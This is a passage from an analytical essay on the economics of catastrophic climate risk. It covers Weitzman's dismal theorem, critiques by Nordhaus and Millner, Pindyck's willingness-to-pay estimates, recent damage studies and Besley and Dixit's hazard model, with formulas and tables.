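Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to averaging the extremes of 22 studies. He argued that if one study has ten observations and another has ten thousand, we should pool the data, and the result will be slightly more precise than the larger study alone. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered an earlier version of this objection. He thought most climate scientists saw the studies as different models, any of which might be wrong, rather than as repeated measurements with one correct model.

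The effect of uncertainty on willingness to pay depends heavily on how the evidence is combined. Newbold and Daigneault (2008), in *Climate Response Uncertainty and the Expected Benefits of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reductions*, combined the distributions from 21 studies in two ways. When they averaged the distributions, uncertainty raised the willingness to pay to avoid climate damage by a factor of 15 to 20. When they multiplied them, as one would with independent evidence, uncertainty made hardly any difference. They suspected that the truth lay in between, and that most climate scientists would prefer something closer to the average.

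Later research has moved towards pooling the evidence. Sherwood and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, multiplied together the likelihoods from physical processes, warming since the nineteenth century and ancient climates. They put 90 per cent of the probability between 2.3 and 4.7 °C. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave 2 to 5 °C as the very likely range, which leaves about a 5 per cent chance above 5 °C. The 18 per cent chance of exceeding 4.5 °C that Kemp and colleagues report is hard to reconcile with these ranges. Some scientists still dissent, including James Hansen and colleagues, who argued in 2023 for a sensitivity of about 4.8 °C.

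Refitting Weitzman's fat-tailed curve to a median of 3 °C and a 5 per cent chance of more than 5 °C lowers the chance of at least 6 °C from 6 to 2 per cent, and the chance of at least 10 °C from 1.4 to 0.2 per cent. These lower figures still depend on the assumed shape of the tail, and they leave out most of the slow release of carbon that Weitzman added in 2009.

A very high climate sensitivity would also take a long time to produce its full warming. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, describes a simple model in which the time the climate takes to settle grows with the square of its sensitivity. However high the sensitivity, warming t years after a doubling of carbon dioxide can't exceed a limit proportional to √t. Temperatures at any given date therefore have an upper bound, and the fat tail appears only in the infinitely distant future, which has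 no weight under even a slight time preference.

Even if warming has an upper limit, the damage from a given temperature is uncertain. Weitzman points out that the damage function in Nordhaus's model takes only 19 per cent of output at 10 °C, though Nordhaus never meant it to be used at such high temperatures. If output would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year for two centuries, people would be 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times. This is equivalent to cutting growth from 2 to 1.9 per cent a year, so the function makes extreme warming look harmless at almost any odds. Weitzman's alternative leaves people with 1 per cent of their consumption at 12 °C. He admits that he made up this figure, and he thinks everyone's damage estimates at such temperatures are made up.

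### A floor under consumption

Nobody can live on 45 cents a year, so the calculation needs a lowest level of consumption, D, below which society is in effect dead. Weitzman derives D from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people accept for running small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they value a statistical life at $10 million. Writing V for this value as a multiple of yearly consumption, he gets

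D = [1 + (η−1)V]^(−1/(η−1))

Estimates for individuals are around V = 100. With η = 2 this gives D = 0.01, so people treat death as being as bad as living on 1 per cent of their consumption. He thinks V could be far higher for the end of civilisation, or of life on Earth, and V = 1,000 gives D = 0.001. Still with η = 2, a society with V = 1,000 would pay 83 per cent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe, and a society with V = 100 would pay 33 per cent.

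The next table shows how much the floor affects the WTP, as a share of consumption, to remove a 0.1 per cent chance of falling to that floor.

| Floor, as a share of normal consumption | WTP if η = 2 | WTP if η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 21% |
| 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 99% |

The expected loss is about 0.1 per cent of consumption in all six cases. With η = 4, a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling to 1 per cent of normal consumption is as bad as a certain fall to 10 per cent. Better knowledge of the odds would help little, because the WTP for the 1 per cent floor would still be 79 per cent if the chance were ten times smaller.

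So the floor makes willingness to pay finite, but its level then determines the share of GDP to spend, and no market or experiment reveals what that level should be. Weitzman uses a rough calculation to illustrate how hard it is to place any upper bound on willingness to pay. He supposes that 10 °C of warming amounts to the death of humanity, and the fat tail gives it a chance of about one in twenty at 800 parts per million. A statistical life in the United States is worth some 200 years of income, so each person should be willing to pay ten years' income to avoid that risk. The delay of centuries would lower this figure, and the death of everyone would raise it.

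Cutting off the temperature tail has a similar effect. Newbold and Daigneault calculated what a guaranteed dollar a century from now is worth today. With one fat-tailed distribution that ran up to 10,000 °C of warming, it was worth 5 × 10^64 dollars. When they cut the distribution off at 50 °C, it was worth 2 cents, practically the same as with no uncertainty. This is weaker evidence against the theorem than it looks, because their example assumes such mild damage that even 50 °C of warming reduces consumption by only a third.

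### When does the sum converge?

Nordhaus rebuilt the argument in a simpler form to find out how special its assumptions are. He assumed that the probability density of a very low consumption level c is proportional to c^k, so a small k means a fat tail. Expected utility is then finite if

k + 2 − η > 0

and expected marginal utility, the average value of an extra dollar, is finite if k + 1 − η > 0. His first example has η = 2.5 and k = 1.5, and he reports that both averages are finite. By his own condition, though, 1.5 + 1 − 2.5 is exactly zero, so expected marginal utility is just infinite while expected utility is finite. In his second example η = 3.5 and k = 1, and both are infinite. A fat tail is therefore not enough to produce the dismal result. The tail has to be very fat, or society very risk-averse.

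Nordhaus looked for such a tail in economic history. Among 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, output per head fell by at least 15 per cent in 11 per cent of ten-year periods and by more than half in about 1 per cent. He measured how quickly collapses become less likely as they get deeper, and found exponents of 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4 for falls of more than 70 per cent. Taking 3 as typical, he concluded that marginal utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show.

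That conclusion is less safe than it looks. His exponents describe the probability of falling below a given level, but k in his formula is the exponent of the density at that level, which is one lower. With an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility is infinite from η = 3. With 2.4, it is infinite from η = 2.4, and the WTP reaches 100 per cent from η = 3.4. Both of these η values lie within the usual range. The evidence is also thin, since the deepest falls in the sample all come from Liberia, and a single country in ruins can still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid.

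Nordhaus's best-known objection supposes that a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. A society with the usual utility function, η above 1 and no floor would pay, even if the chance of impact were one in 10^20 or one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of extinction when prevention is ruinously expensive, so he thinks it is more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Weitzman replied that Nordhaus uses the same utility function in all his own models. If it can't be trusted in extreme cases, the results of those models also depend on an arbitrary choice, as Weitzman had argued.

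### A theorem without a policy

Nordhaus also observed that the theorem does not include policy. It describes how bad an uncertain future is, but a government has to compare the futures that different policies would produce, so a loss that no policy can prevent is irrelevant to its choice. For example, if the worst asteroids cannot be stopped, they should not affect spending on asteroid defence, however terrible they are.

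Millner sets out a related point made by other economists. An infinite value for the first certain dollar sent to the future means only that society should send more than one. If society could store a tenth of its consumption with perfect safety, future consumption could never fall below that amount. The value of a further dollar would then be finite, and the best amount to save would lie somewhere between nothing and everything.

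Millner accepts the logic but doubts that such a store exists. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that catastrophe remains possible under a wide range of policies. He therefore lets spending change the odds instead. At high temperatures T, he assumes that the probability density falls as T^(−g), where g may rise with spending, and that damage shrinks consumption as T^(−γ). Expected utility is finite only if

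g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

If this condition holds at every level of spending, standard cost-benefit analysis works. If it holds only above some level, society must spend at least that much. If it never holds, no amount short of everything is enough. The next table shows the value of η at which, by this condition, the calculation breaks down for three tails and two damage functions.

| Tail of the temperature distribution | Mild damage (γ = 2) | Steep damage (γ = 6.75) |
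|---|---|---|
| Model of Roe and Baker, which Millner uses (g = 2) | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| Weitzman's fat tail of 2011 (g = 3.97) | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| The same curve refitted to the 2021 range (g = 5.5) | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The mild exponent comes from Nordhaus's damage function and the steep one from Weitzman's. With steep damage, a decade of progress in estimating climate sensitivity raises the threshold for η only from 1.4 to 1.7, still below the values most economists prefer. Evidence about damage at high temperatures would change the answer more than further evidence about the temperatures.

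The bound on warming at any given date removes the infinitely hot cases, but Millner argues that it may not keep expected utility finite. The usual damage functions leave people something to consume at any finite temperature, even one at which human blood would boil. If consumption instead reaches zero at a finite temperature that has any chance of occurring, expected utility is infinitely bad for every η of 1 or more. He cites work by Simon Dietz using the model behind the Stern Review, in which consumption falls to zero in some runs with a climate sensitivity of only 3 °C.

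Weitzman considered the dispute over infinity "a side show". He was concerned that the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends on details nobody can check, such as the shape of the damage function at 10 °C or where the analyst cuts off the tail. He never proposed spending all consumption, or any other particular share. He thought fat tails justified stronger cuts in emissions than standard models recommended, but could not say how much stronger, and he wanted economists to present their figures with less confidence.

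He also argued that disagreement over the tail should not be settled by a compromise halfway between the two views. If a policymaker gives even odds to the fat and thin tails, the fat one should carry more weight, because wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly planning for it. Similarly, a homeowner who hears from one adviser that fire insurance is unnecessary and from another that it is essential would lean towards buying it. This seems right, and expected utility already implies it, but it doesn't settle how large the premium should be.

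### Should very small probabilities decide?

With η = 4 and a floor of 1 per cent, removing a one-in-a-million chance of ruin is worth 21 per cent of consumption. Many people think a calculation with this result must have gone wrong. The problem resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs the finite sacrifice of living as a believer. A common reply is that some other god might reward the opposite conduct, and the wager gives no way to choose between two infinite prizes. The dismal theorem has the same difficulty without a floor, because every policy that leaves some chance of zero consumption is then infinitely bad. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one such policy to another.

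Nordhaus complained that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over countless possible disasters. Weitzman answered that there are only about half a dozen serious candidates, among them pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. He thought each deserved its own rough estimate, and that the other threats were no reason to disregard climate.

#### Ignoring them

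The simplest remedy is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men ignore. The rule matches ordinary behaviour and spares governments from acting on probabilities that have no evidence behind them.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold also has serious defects. The result depends on how finely we divide the possibilities, since we can split any catastrophe into variants that each fall below the threshold. Small risks accumulate, so a society that takes a thousand independent risks of one in 10,000 has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Weitzman objected to the practice in climate models, where analysts in effect treat small, imprecise probabilities as exactly zero.

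For climate, the threshold would make less difference than one might expect. Weitzman's original odds of 5 and 1 per cent are far above it. On the fat-tailed curve refitted to the 2021 evidence, a doubling of carbon dioxide still has a one-in-450 chance of causing 10 °C of warming, and the chance falls to about one in 10,000 only at 20 °C. Buffon's rule would therefore remove the infinity while still counting most of the extreme warming that worries climate scientists.

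#### The case for taking them seriously

Two recent papers in philosophy argue that every way of avoiding such conclusions has serious drawbacks. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of 99.9 per cent. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and almost certainly dies that night.

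To escape, the person must either refuse some trade that offers a vast gain for a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that allow such a refusal timid, and theories that accept all the trades reckless. They do not claim that recklessness is correct, only that each of the three options is hard to accept.

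Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) goes further and defends the reckless view. Someone who rejects it, he argues, must either be absurdly sensitive to minute differences in probability or give inconsistent verdicts on choices with the same structure. Their decisions may also depend on distant events they can't affect, such as how much happiness there was in an ancient civilisation. These are powerful arguments against any sharp threshold, but they don't show that ruin is infinitely bad. A government can accept them and still ask how much worse extinction is than a severe depression.

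The usual utility function gives great weight to extreme losses and little to large gains. If η = 2, society would refuse a gamble with a 49 per cent chance of unlimited riches and a 51 per cent chance of losing half its consumption. It would also pay almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of having nothing. Few people defend this combination on principle. Economists use the function because it is convenient and fits ordinary choices fairly well.

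#### Bounded utility

Millner thinks that the real fault lies in the utility function. He recommends one in which society's aversion to risk fades as consumption approaches zero, so that even total loss is finitely bad:

U = ζ(ν + c/η)^(1−η)

Here c is consumption, ζ (zeta) is a scaling constant and ν (nu) sets how bad total loss is. When ν = 0, the function reduces to the usual one. Millner finds that the value of a guaranteed future dollar differs by a factor of about 100 million between ν = 0.001 and ν = 1, but changes little above 1. He suggests that values above 1 might suit fat-tailed risks. The table applies his function, with η = 4, to a 0.1 per cent chance of losing everything.

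| ν | Risk aversion at today's consumption | WTP, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16% |

The stable results above ν = 1 assume a society less risk-averse about everyday losses than even Stern did. The middle row looks more sensible, since it combines ordinary caution with a modest payment. But the societies in the first two rows would behave much alike in ordinary circumstances, even though one would pay more than thirty times as much as the other. We therefore can't tell which of them we resemble by observing how people handle everyday risks.

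Surveys of how much people would pay to avoid catastrophe may not settle the question either. Millner shows that society's total utility can be unbounded even if each person's is bounded, if the population includes a few extremely risk-averse people. On this view, small budgets for asteroid defence don't prove that society as a whole would pay little. But adding up utilities this way gives the most risk-averse people enormous influence, which is a reason to doubt the method.

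Millner raises another problem that changing the utility function can't fix. Consumption near zero means mass death, yet Weitzman's formula tracks the average wellbeing of whoever is alive. He prefers to subtract a fixed amount from each living person's wellbeing and add up the results. The fixed amount is the level of wellbeing at which an extra life makes the world neither better nor worse. Under this rule, a catastrophe that kills people removes their wellbeing from the total instead of counting them as living in infinite misery, so it reduces welfare by less.

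## Pindyck's estimate: at most two or three per cent of consumption

Weitzman's theorem doesn't tell a government how much to spend. Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to estimate an amount. He agreed that the usual analyses neglect unlikely outcomes, so he used whole probability distributions for warming and damage, but he gave them thin tails, which keep the answer finite. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2009) found that willingness to pay to limit warming is generally below 2 per cent of consumption. In *Modeling the Impact of Warming in Climate Change Economics*, Pindyck (2010) estimated that it is generally at most 2 or 3 per cent.

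### Two distributions

Pindyck assumes that greenhouse gases double overnight, and he treats climate sensitivity as the warming a century later, T. The 22 studies that Weitzman also used gave him a mean of 3 °C, a 5 per cent chance of at least 7 °C and a 1 per cent chance of at least 10 °C. He fitted a displaced gamma distribution to these three figures. The probability density at T is proportional to

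(T + 1.13)^2.8 × e^(−0.92(T + 1.13))

The power term makes the curve rise from its starting point at −1.13 °C, and the exponential term then pulls it down, so the curve is skewed towards higher temperatures but has a thin tail. It implies a 21 per cent chance of warming above 4.5 °C and a 3 per cent chance of cooling. After the first century, warming continues and slowly approaches 2T.

Pindyck also gave the damage from warming a probability distribution. The IPCC's 2007 assessment, drawing on four integrated assessment models, put the loss from 4 °C of warming at 1 to 5 per cent of GDP. Pindyck took 3 per cent as the mean, with a 17 per cent chance of a loss below 1 per cent and the same chance of one above 5 per cent. In the simpler form of his model, warming of T °C leaves society with a fraction e^(−βT²) of the consumption it would otherwise have had, where β has a mean of 0.0019 and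 follows a second displaced gamma distribution.

The WTP for a warming limit τ (here a temperature, not a tax) is the share w that satisfies

(1−w)^(1−η) × G(τ) = G(no limit)

G is the expected sum of C^(1−η) over the next 500 years, discounted at δ. Pindyck represents the limit by cutting off the temperature distribution at τ and scaling up the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1. A limit of 3 °C removes the hottest 43 per cent of outcomes and lowers average warming to about 1.5 °C, so this policy does much more than prevent extremes. He does not estimate what the policy would cost.

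### Level or growth

Warming can lower the level of GDP or its growth rate. Pindyck illustrates the difference with a temperature that rises by 0.1 °C a year for fifty years and then falls back at the same speed. If warming affects the level, consumption is back on its old path after a century. If it affects growth, the lost ground is never made up. His growth version is

yearly growth = g − γT

with γ averaging 0.000136, so each degree takes 0.0136 percentage points off yearly growth. He chose γ so that both versions give the same loss after a century at 4 °C. The table follows that case over his 500 years, with β and γ at their averages.

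| Years from now | Warming | Consumption lost, level version | Consumption lost, growth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3 °C | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 4 °C | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 6 °C | 6.6% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 7.8 °C | 11% | 32% |

Warming eventually does far more harm in the growth version than in the level version, but the growth version usually gives a lower WTP because warming does less harm in the first century, which carries the most weight. If society knew that warming would reach 6 °C in a century, at η = 2 it would pay 3 per cent of consumption to prevent all of it in the level version and 2.2 per cent in the growth version. For a limit near 3 °C, the two versions give almost the same WTP.

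Pindyck preferred the growth version because some damage, such as lost species and human deaths, is permanent, and money spent on sea walls can't go into research or factories. He also cited Dell, Jones and Olken, who found in data from 136 countries that higher temperatures reduce growth in poor countries.

Their estimates are much larger than his. A follow-up that allowed for adaptation estimated the loss at 0.51 percentage points of yearly growth per degree, again only in poor countries. These countries produced 27 per cent of world GDP, so the loss for the world is about 0.14 points, ten times Pindyck's γ. Pindyck took the form of the relation from the data but its size from the models. With a γ ten times as large, his formula gives a WTP of 12 per cent instead of 1 per cent to avoid a known 3 °C of warming at η = 2.

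That figure is probably too high, because newer evidence supports an estimate between the two versions. Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, cite Nath, Ramey and Klenow, who tested how long the effect of a hot year lasts. Their results imply that a permanent 1 °C of warming lowers GDP by 2 to 3 per cent. At 4 °C the loss would be roughly 8 to 12 per cent, still about three times Pindyck's average.

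### What raises the figure

Pindyck chose his other inputs to favour future generations. He set time preference at zero, risk aversion at about 2 and growth at around 2 per cent a year, the low end of its historical range. With only the temperature uncertain, preventing all warming is then worth 1.1 per cent of consumption, and holding it to 3 °C is worth half a per cent. The table shows how the second figure changes in the growth version under other assumptions.

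| Assumptions | WTP to hold warming to 3 °C, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|
| η = 2, δ = 0, only temperature uncertain | 0.5% |
| η = 2, δ = 0, 50% more variance in temperature | 0.7% |
| η = 2, δ = 0, twice the damage | 1.1% |
| η = 1, δ = 0, temperature and damage uncertain | almost 6% |
| η = 1, δ = 1%, temperature and damage uncertain | under 2% |
| η = 1, δ = 0, warming arrives in 75 years instead of 100 | 8% |
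| η = 1, δ = 0, average warming of 5 °C | 10% |

The high figures all depend on Stern's η of 1 and almost no time preference. Pindyck concluded that the evidence supported moderate cuts in emissions and a slow start, since technology would become cheaper and research over the next ten or twenty years might settle some of the questions. He left two opposing considerations out of the calculation. Carbon dioxide is very hard to remove once it is in the air, which favours acting early, and money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover if the danger turns out to be small, which favours waiting.

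Pindyck did not mean that society should do nothing. He pointed out that 2 per cent would come to about $300 billion a year in the United States. That figure is 2 per cent of GDP, but his estimate of willingness to pay is a share of consumption, so it justifies a somewhat smaller sum.

Pindyck's estimate is low mainly because he assumes much less damage at high temperatures than Weitzman does. At 12 °C, consumption falls by 24 per cent with Pindyck's average β and by 99 per cent with Weitzman's function. The thin tail matters less, since Pindyck's 1 per cent chance of 10 °C is close to the 1.4 per cent on Weitzman's fat-tailed curve. Pindyck's example of an extreme outcome, 7 °C of warming with unusually high damage, lowers GDP by 9 per cent after a century, and he puts the chance of anything as bad at under 1 per cent. At 2 per cent annual growth, people would still be almost seven times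 as rich as we are after this loss.

### Why more risk aversion can lower the payment

A higher η raised the WTP in the simple example of a 5 per cent chance of losing half of consumption, but it lowers the WTP in Pindyck's model. A formula from Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty*, shows both effects at once. Let p be the share of today's consumption that society would pay, once, to prevent a loss of a fraction D at a date t years away. If growth g is known, then for any η other than 1,

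(1−p)^(1−η) = 1 + e^(−δt) × e^((1−η)gt) × E[(1−D)^(1−η) − 1]

The last factor grows with η, because a deep loss hurts a more risk-averse society more. The factor e^((1−η)gt) shrinks with η, because it discounts the losses of people who will be richer. The simple example had no growth, so it left out the second effect. The next table keeps the 5 per cent chance of disaster and a δ of zero, but adds a century of 2 per cent growth, which makes people 7.4 times as rich.

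| η | Loss of half, no growth | Loss of half, after a century of growth | Loss of 99%, after a century of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 21% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 0.7% | 40% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.14% | 69% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 0.03% | 80% |

Higher risk aversion (η) raises the payment only if the disaster leaves people much poorer than we are today. A loss of nine-tenths would leave them about a quarter poorer than us, and even then the payment falls from 10.9 per cent at η = 1 to 3.8 per cent at η = 4. Pindyck's likely outcomes are all far less severe, so the effect of a higher η in his model is almost entirely to reduce the weight on losses to richer descendants, whereas in Weitzman's theorem it is almost entirely to increase the weight on ruinous losses.

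### When a lower estimate is bad news

The same formula shows how much it matters that the temperature is uncertain. With η = 1 and Pindyck's level damage, it reduces to

log(1−p) = −β × e^(−δt) × (mean² + variance)

where the mean and variance are those of T. Variance raises the payment because damage grows with the square of the temperature, so an extra degree on the hot side does more harm than a degree less on the cool side saves. Freeman and colleagues prove a more general result. If a change in the evidence spreads out the possible temperatures without altering their average, a risk-averse society should pay more, provided that damage rises at an increasing rate and that warming and growth are independent.

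They applied this to the IPCC's 2013 revision, which lowered the bottom of the likely range of climate sensitivity and no longer gave a best estimate, previously 3 °C. In their example the average falls slightly, from 3.12 to 3.08 °C, but the variance rises by more than enough to offset this. The payment therefore rises slightly, from 6.9 to 7.0 per cent of consumption with the β they use elsewhere in the paper.

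The example also depends on their decision to raise the most likely outcome from 3 to 3.25 °C when they added the cooler ones. The IPCC had given no such figure. If the most likely outcome stays at 3 °C, the payment drops to 6.5 per cent, and the good news no longer justifies spending more. A wider range can justify more spending, but the IPCC's revision is weak evidence for this.

*Uncertain outcomes and climate change policy* (Pindyck, 2012), the published version of Pindyck's first paper, also concludes that uncertainty affects WTP more than the expected outcome does. At η = 2, WTP is still small, rising from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent.

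### Are the inputs invented?

Pindyck knew that his damage figures were weak. Nobody has lived through 7 °C of warming, and he noted that the models might agree only because their authors had used similar ad hoc damage functions. He still took the figures "at face value", arguing that if very high temperatures matter most, calling their effects unknowable "gives us no handle on policy".

He later changed his mind about the models. In a 2013 article in the *Journal of Economic Literature* he called integrated assessment models "close to useless" for policy analysis. He wrote that modellers choose the discount rate arbitrarily, that their damage functions have no foundation in theory or data, and that the models are no use for assessing catastrophe. This criticism also applies to his own earlier estimate, because its damage distribution came from those models.

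As an alternative, in 2019 Pindyck published a survey that asked economists and climate scientists how likely climate change is to cut GDP by 20 per cent or more, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent it. From the answers he calculated a cost per tonne of carbon dioxide of $200 or more, or $80 to $100 if he dropped the outliers and kept only the experts who were confident in their answers. A survey makes it clear that the numbers are opinions. But the experts have no more experience of a world 5 °C warmer than the modellers do, and the survey produced a cost per tonne rather than a share of GDP.

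Any budget implies an estimate of the damage and the odds, and rough calculations help show which inputs matter. Pindyck's tables show that the WTP doubles when damage doubles but rises by only about a third when the variance of temperature rises by half. This is a reason for researchers to focus on damage, and it would hold even if every figure in the tables were too low. His ceiling of 2 or 3 per cent is much less secure, because it is only as reliable as the estimate that 4 °C of warming costs 3 per cent of GDP.

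### Newer estimates of damage

Most estimates since 2009 are higher, though they vary widely. Science Media Center Germany's 2026 fact sheet on the cost of climate change, *Was kostet der Klimawandel?*, attributes much of the variation to the studies' methods and the kinds of harm they count.

The highest prominent estimate comes from Bilal and Känzig. Earlier studies compared countries and found that a permanent degree of local warming costs 1 to 3 per cent of GDP. Bilal and Känzig instead used global temperature, including over the oceans, and tracked GDP for ten years after each year's departure from the long-run temperature trend. In data on 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, an unexpected rise of 1 °C lowers world GDP per head by 14 per cent after six years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6 to 22. About half of the temperature rise fades, so they calculate that a permanent degree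 would cost 22 per cent. A series for 43 countries that starts in 1860 gives 34 per cent.

They then put these effects into a growth model in which warming reaches 3 °C above preindustrial levels by 2100, 2 °C more than in 2024. GDP per head in 2100 is 53 per cent lower than it would be without further warming, with a confidence interval of 29 to 77 per cent. The welfare loss is equivalent to permanently giving up 35 per cent of consumption, although they use a δ of 2 per cent. When they use local temperatures in the same model, the welfare loss is 5 per cent.

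Bilal and Känzig attribute the gap to extreme weather. Global temperature predicts droughts, heat, storms and heavy rain much better than a country's own temperature does, and these extremes account for about half of the effect. Studies that compare countries in the same year also cancel out anything that hits all of them at once, though this keeps a global recession from distorting their results. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), a synthesis of recent research, leaves Bilal and Känzig out because methods like theirs make it harder to control for other things that change over time.

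They answer that the result survives controls for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and also holds when they exclude El Niño and volcanic eruptions. These checks are substantial, but the estimate still extrapolates from brief temperature fluctuations to several degrees of lasting warming. It also implies that world GDP per head would be over 20 per cent higher today if the planet had not warmed since 1960. They argue that nobody noticed because the loss built up in small steps, which is possible, but that is a lot of output to overlook.

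A study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published in *Nature* in April 2024, projected that climate change would leave global income 19 per cent lower by mid-century than it would otherwise be. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, built the result into its scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*. Other researchers then found errors, and the authors retracted the paper in December 2025. The Associated Press (2025), in *Researchers slightly lower study's estimate of drop in global income*, reported that faulty data for Uzbekistan from 1995 to 1999 had strongly influenced the result and that the authors had understated the statistical uncertainty.

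Their revised figure is 17 per cent, and a blog summary, *A Redacted And Now Revised Climate Change Paper Doesn’t Bode Well*, gives the range as 6 to 31 per cent. In *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), PIK says that the authors will submit the new version for peer review and that they still find damage greater than the cost of cutting emissions. The central estimate barely moved, but a result that depends so much on five years of data from one country deserves less weight than a global average usually gets.

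Two studies from 2026 give less dramatic figures. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner found that accounting for the seasons in which warming occurs adds 0.052 percentage points to the estimated loss of yearly growth by mid-century, about 16 per cent more damage than the usual method shows. The usual estimate and this addition together come to almost 0.4 points a year. Pindyck's γ would reduce yearly growth by about 0.03 points at 2 °C.

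LSE's *Climate change could cause damages equivalent to up to 20% of GDP* reports on a study of the United Kingdom led by James Rising of the University of Delaware. The researchers estimate that 4 °C of warming by 2100 would cause damage equivalent to 2 to 20 per cent of GDP, with a central estimate of 10 per cent, counting harm to welfare as well as to the economy. Half of the expected damage comes from catastrophes, such as the destabilisation of the polar ice sheets, and other risks that nobody can yet quantify with certainty. The researchers say they can't tell whether their total is too high or too low, partly because they leave out many ways of adapting.

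If 4 °C of warming costs 10 per cent instead of 3, Pindyck's level formula at η = 2 raises the WTP to avoid that warming altogether from 1.3 to 4.5 per cent of consumption. This exceeds his ceiling without assuming a fat tail, a low η or the results of Bilal and Känzig. Even someone who gives their 35 per cent only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise puts the WTP at 1 per cent, would get an average of 4.4 per cent.

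## Besley and Dixit's calculator: a catastrophe whose odds rise with emissions

In Pindyck's calculation, society pays for a limit on warming and gets exactly that limit. Real policies cut emissions, which makes disaster somewhat less likely. Timothy Besley of the London School of Economics and Avinash Dixit of Princeton University modelled this link in a spreadsheet, so that anyone can change the assumptions. *Comparing Alternative Policies Against Environmental Catastrophes* (2017) presents the first version, and *Environmental catastrophes and mitigation policies in a multiregion world* (2018) presents a revised one that covers several regions. The two versions use different assumptions and give different answers.

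### A hazard that grows with the stock

In the model, a catastrophe has a yearly chance λ (the hazard rate) of striking, which rises with the stock of greenhouse gases in the air. Each year there is also a small chance q that someone finds a technology that solves the whole problem, such as cheap removal of carbon from the air, after which no more catastrophes occur.

Every year therefore has four possible outcomes, since the catastrophe may or may not strike and the technology may or may not arrive. Besley and Dixit weight the four by their probabilities and link each year to the next, when the stock is larger and the hazard higher. With Y for today's GDP, r for the discount rate, g for growth and K for the cost of one catastrophe, which grows in step with GDP, the economy is worth

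V = Y(1+r)/(r−g) − KΛ

The first term is the present value of all future GDP if nothing goes wrong. The second subtracts the expected cost of catastrophes, where Λ (capital lambda) adds up the hazards of all future years, with less weight on distant ones:

Λ = sum over years t of λ_t × [(1+g)(1−q)/(1+r)]^t

The factor 1−q is there because the technology may have arrived by then. If a policy lowers Λ to Λ′, the WTP for it, as a share of GDP in every future year, is

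w = (r−g)/(1+r) × K/Y × (Λ − Λ′)

For the hazard, Besley and Dixit needed a curve that starts near zero, steepens and levels off at 100 per cent. They chose

λ = S^1.5 / (20,000 + S^1.5)

S is the stock added from now on, and one unit is the long-lasting part of a year's emissions at today's rate. Besley and Dixit leave out the 60 per cent of emissions that they expect to dissipate quickly. They assume that half of the rest stays in the air for ever and the other half decays by 3 per cent a year. The next table shows the resulting hazard if emissions grow by 3 per cent a year, and if a policy slows that growth to 2.1 per cent.

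| Years from now | Hazard per year, emissions growing 3% | Hazard per year, emissions growing 2.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 60 | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 80 | 17% | 9% |
| 100 | 34% | 16% |

Besley and Dixit describe this as the simplest way to model a fat tail. They use the term loosely, because each catastrophe has a fixed cost and the ruinous losses behind Weitzman's theorem cannot occur. The result depends only on the expected loss, λ times K, so risk aversion enters only if the user builds it into K.

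### The value of removing the risk and of reducing it

Besley and Dixit summarised the first version in a column for the policy site VoxEU. In that version, a catastrophe permanently lowers consumption by 5 per cent, about as much as five years of productivity growth adds, and also costs a lump sum worth one year's consumption. They considered this definition fairly benign and in line with IPCC estimates for 4 °C of warming. The table compares this version with the revised one.

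| | First version (2017) | Revised version (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 2% | 5% |
| Cost of a catastrophe | 5% of consumption for ever, plus one year's consumption | Two years' GDP |
| Yearly chance of a technological solution | 0.3% | 1% |
| Years until the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 90% | 58 | 71 |
| WTP to remove all the risk | 16% of consumption | 8.2% of GDP |
| WTP for a 30% cut | 5.8% of consumption | 3.3% of GDP |

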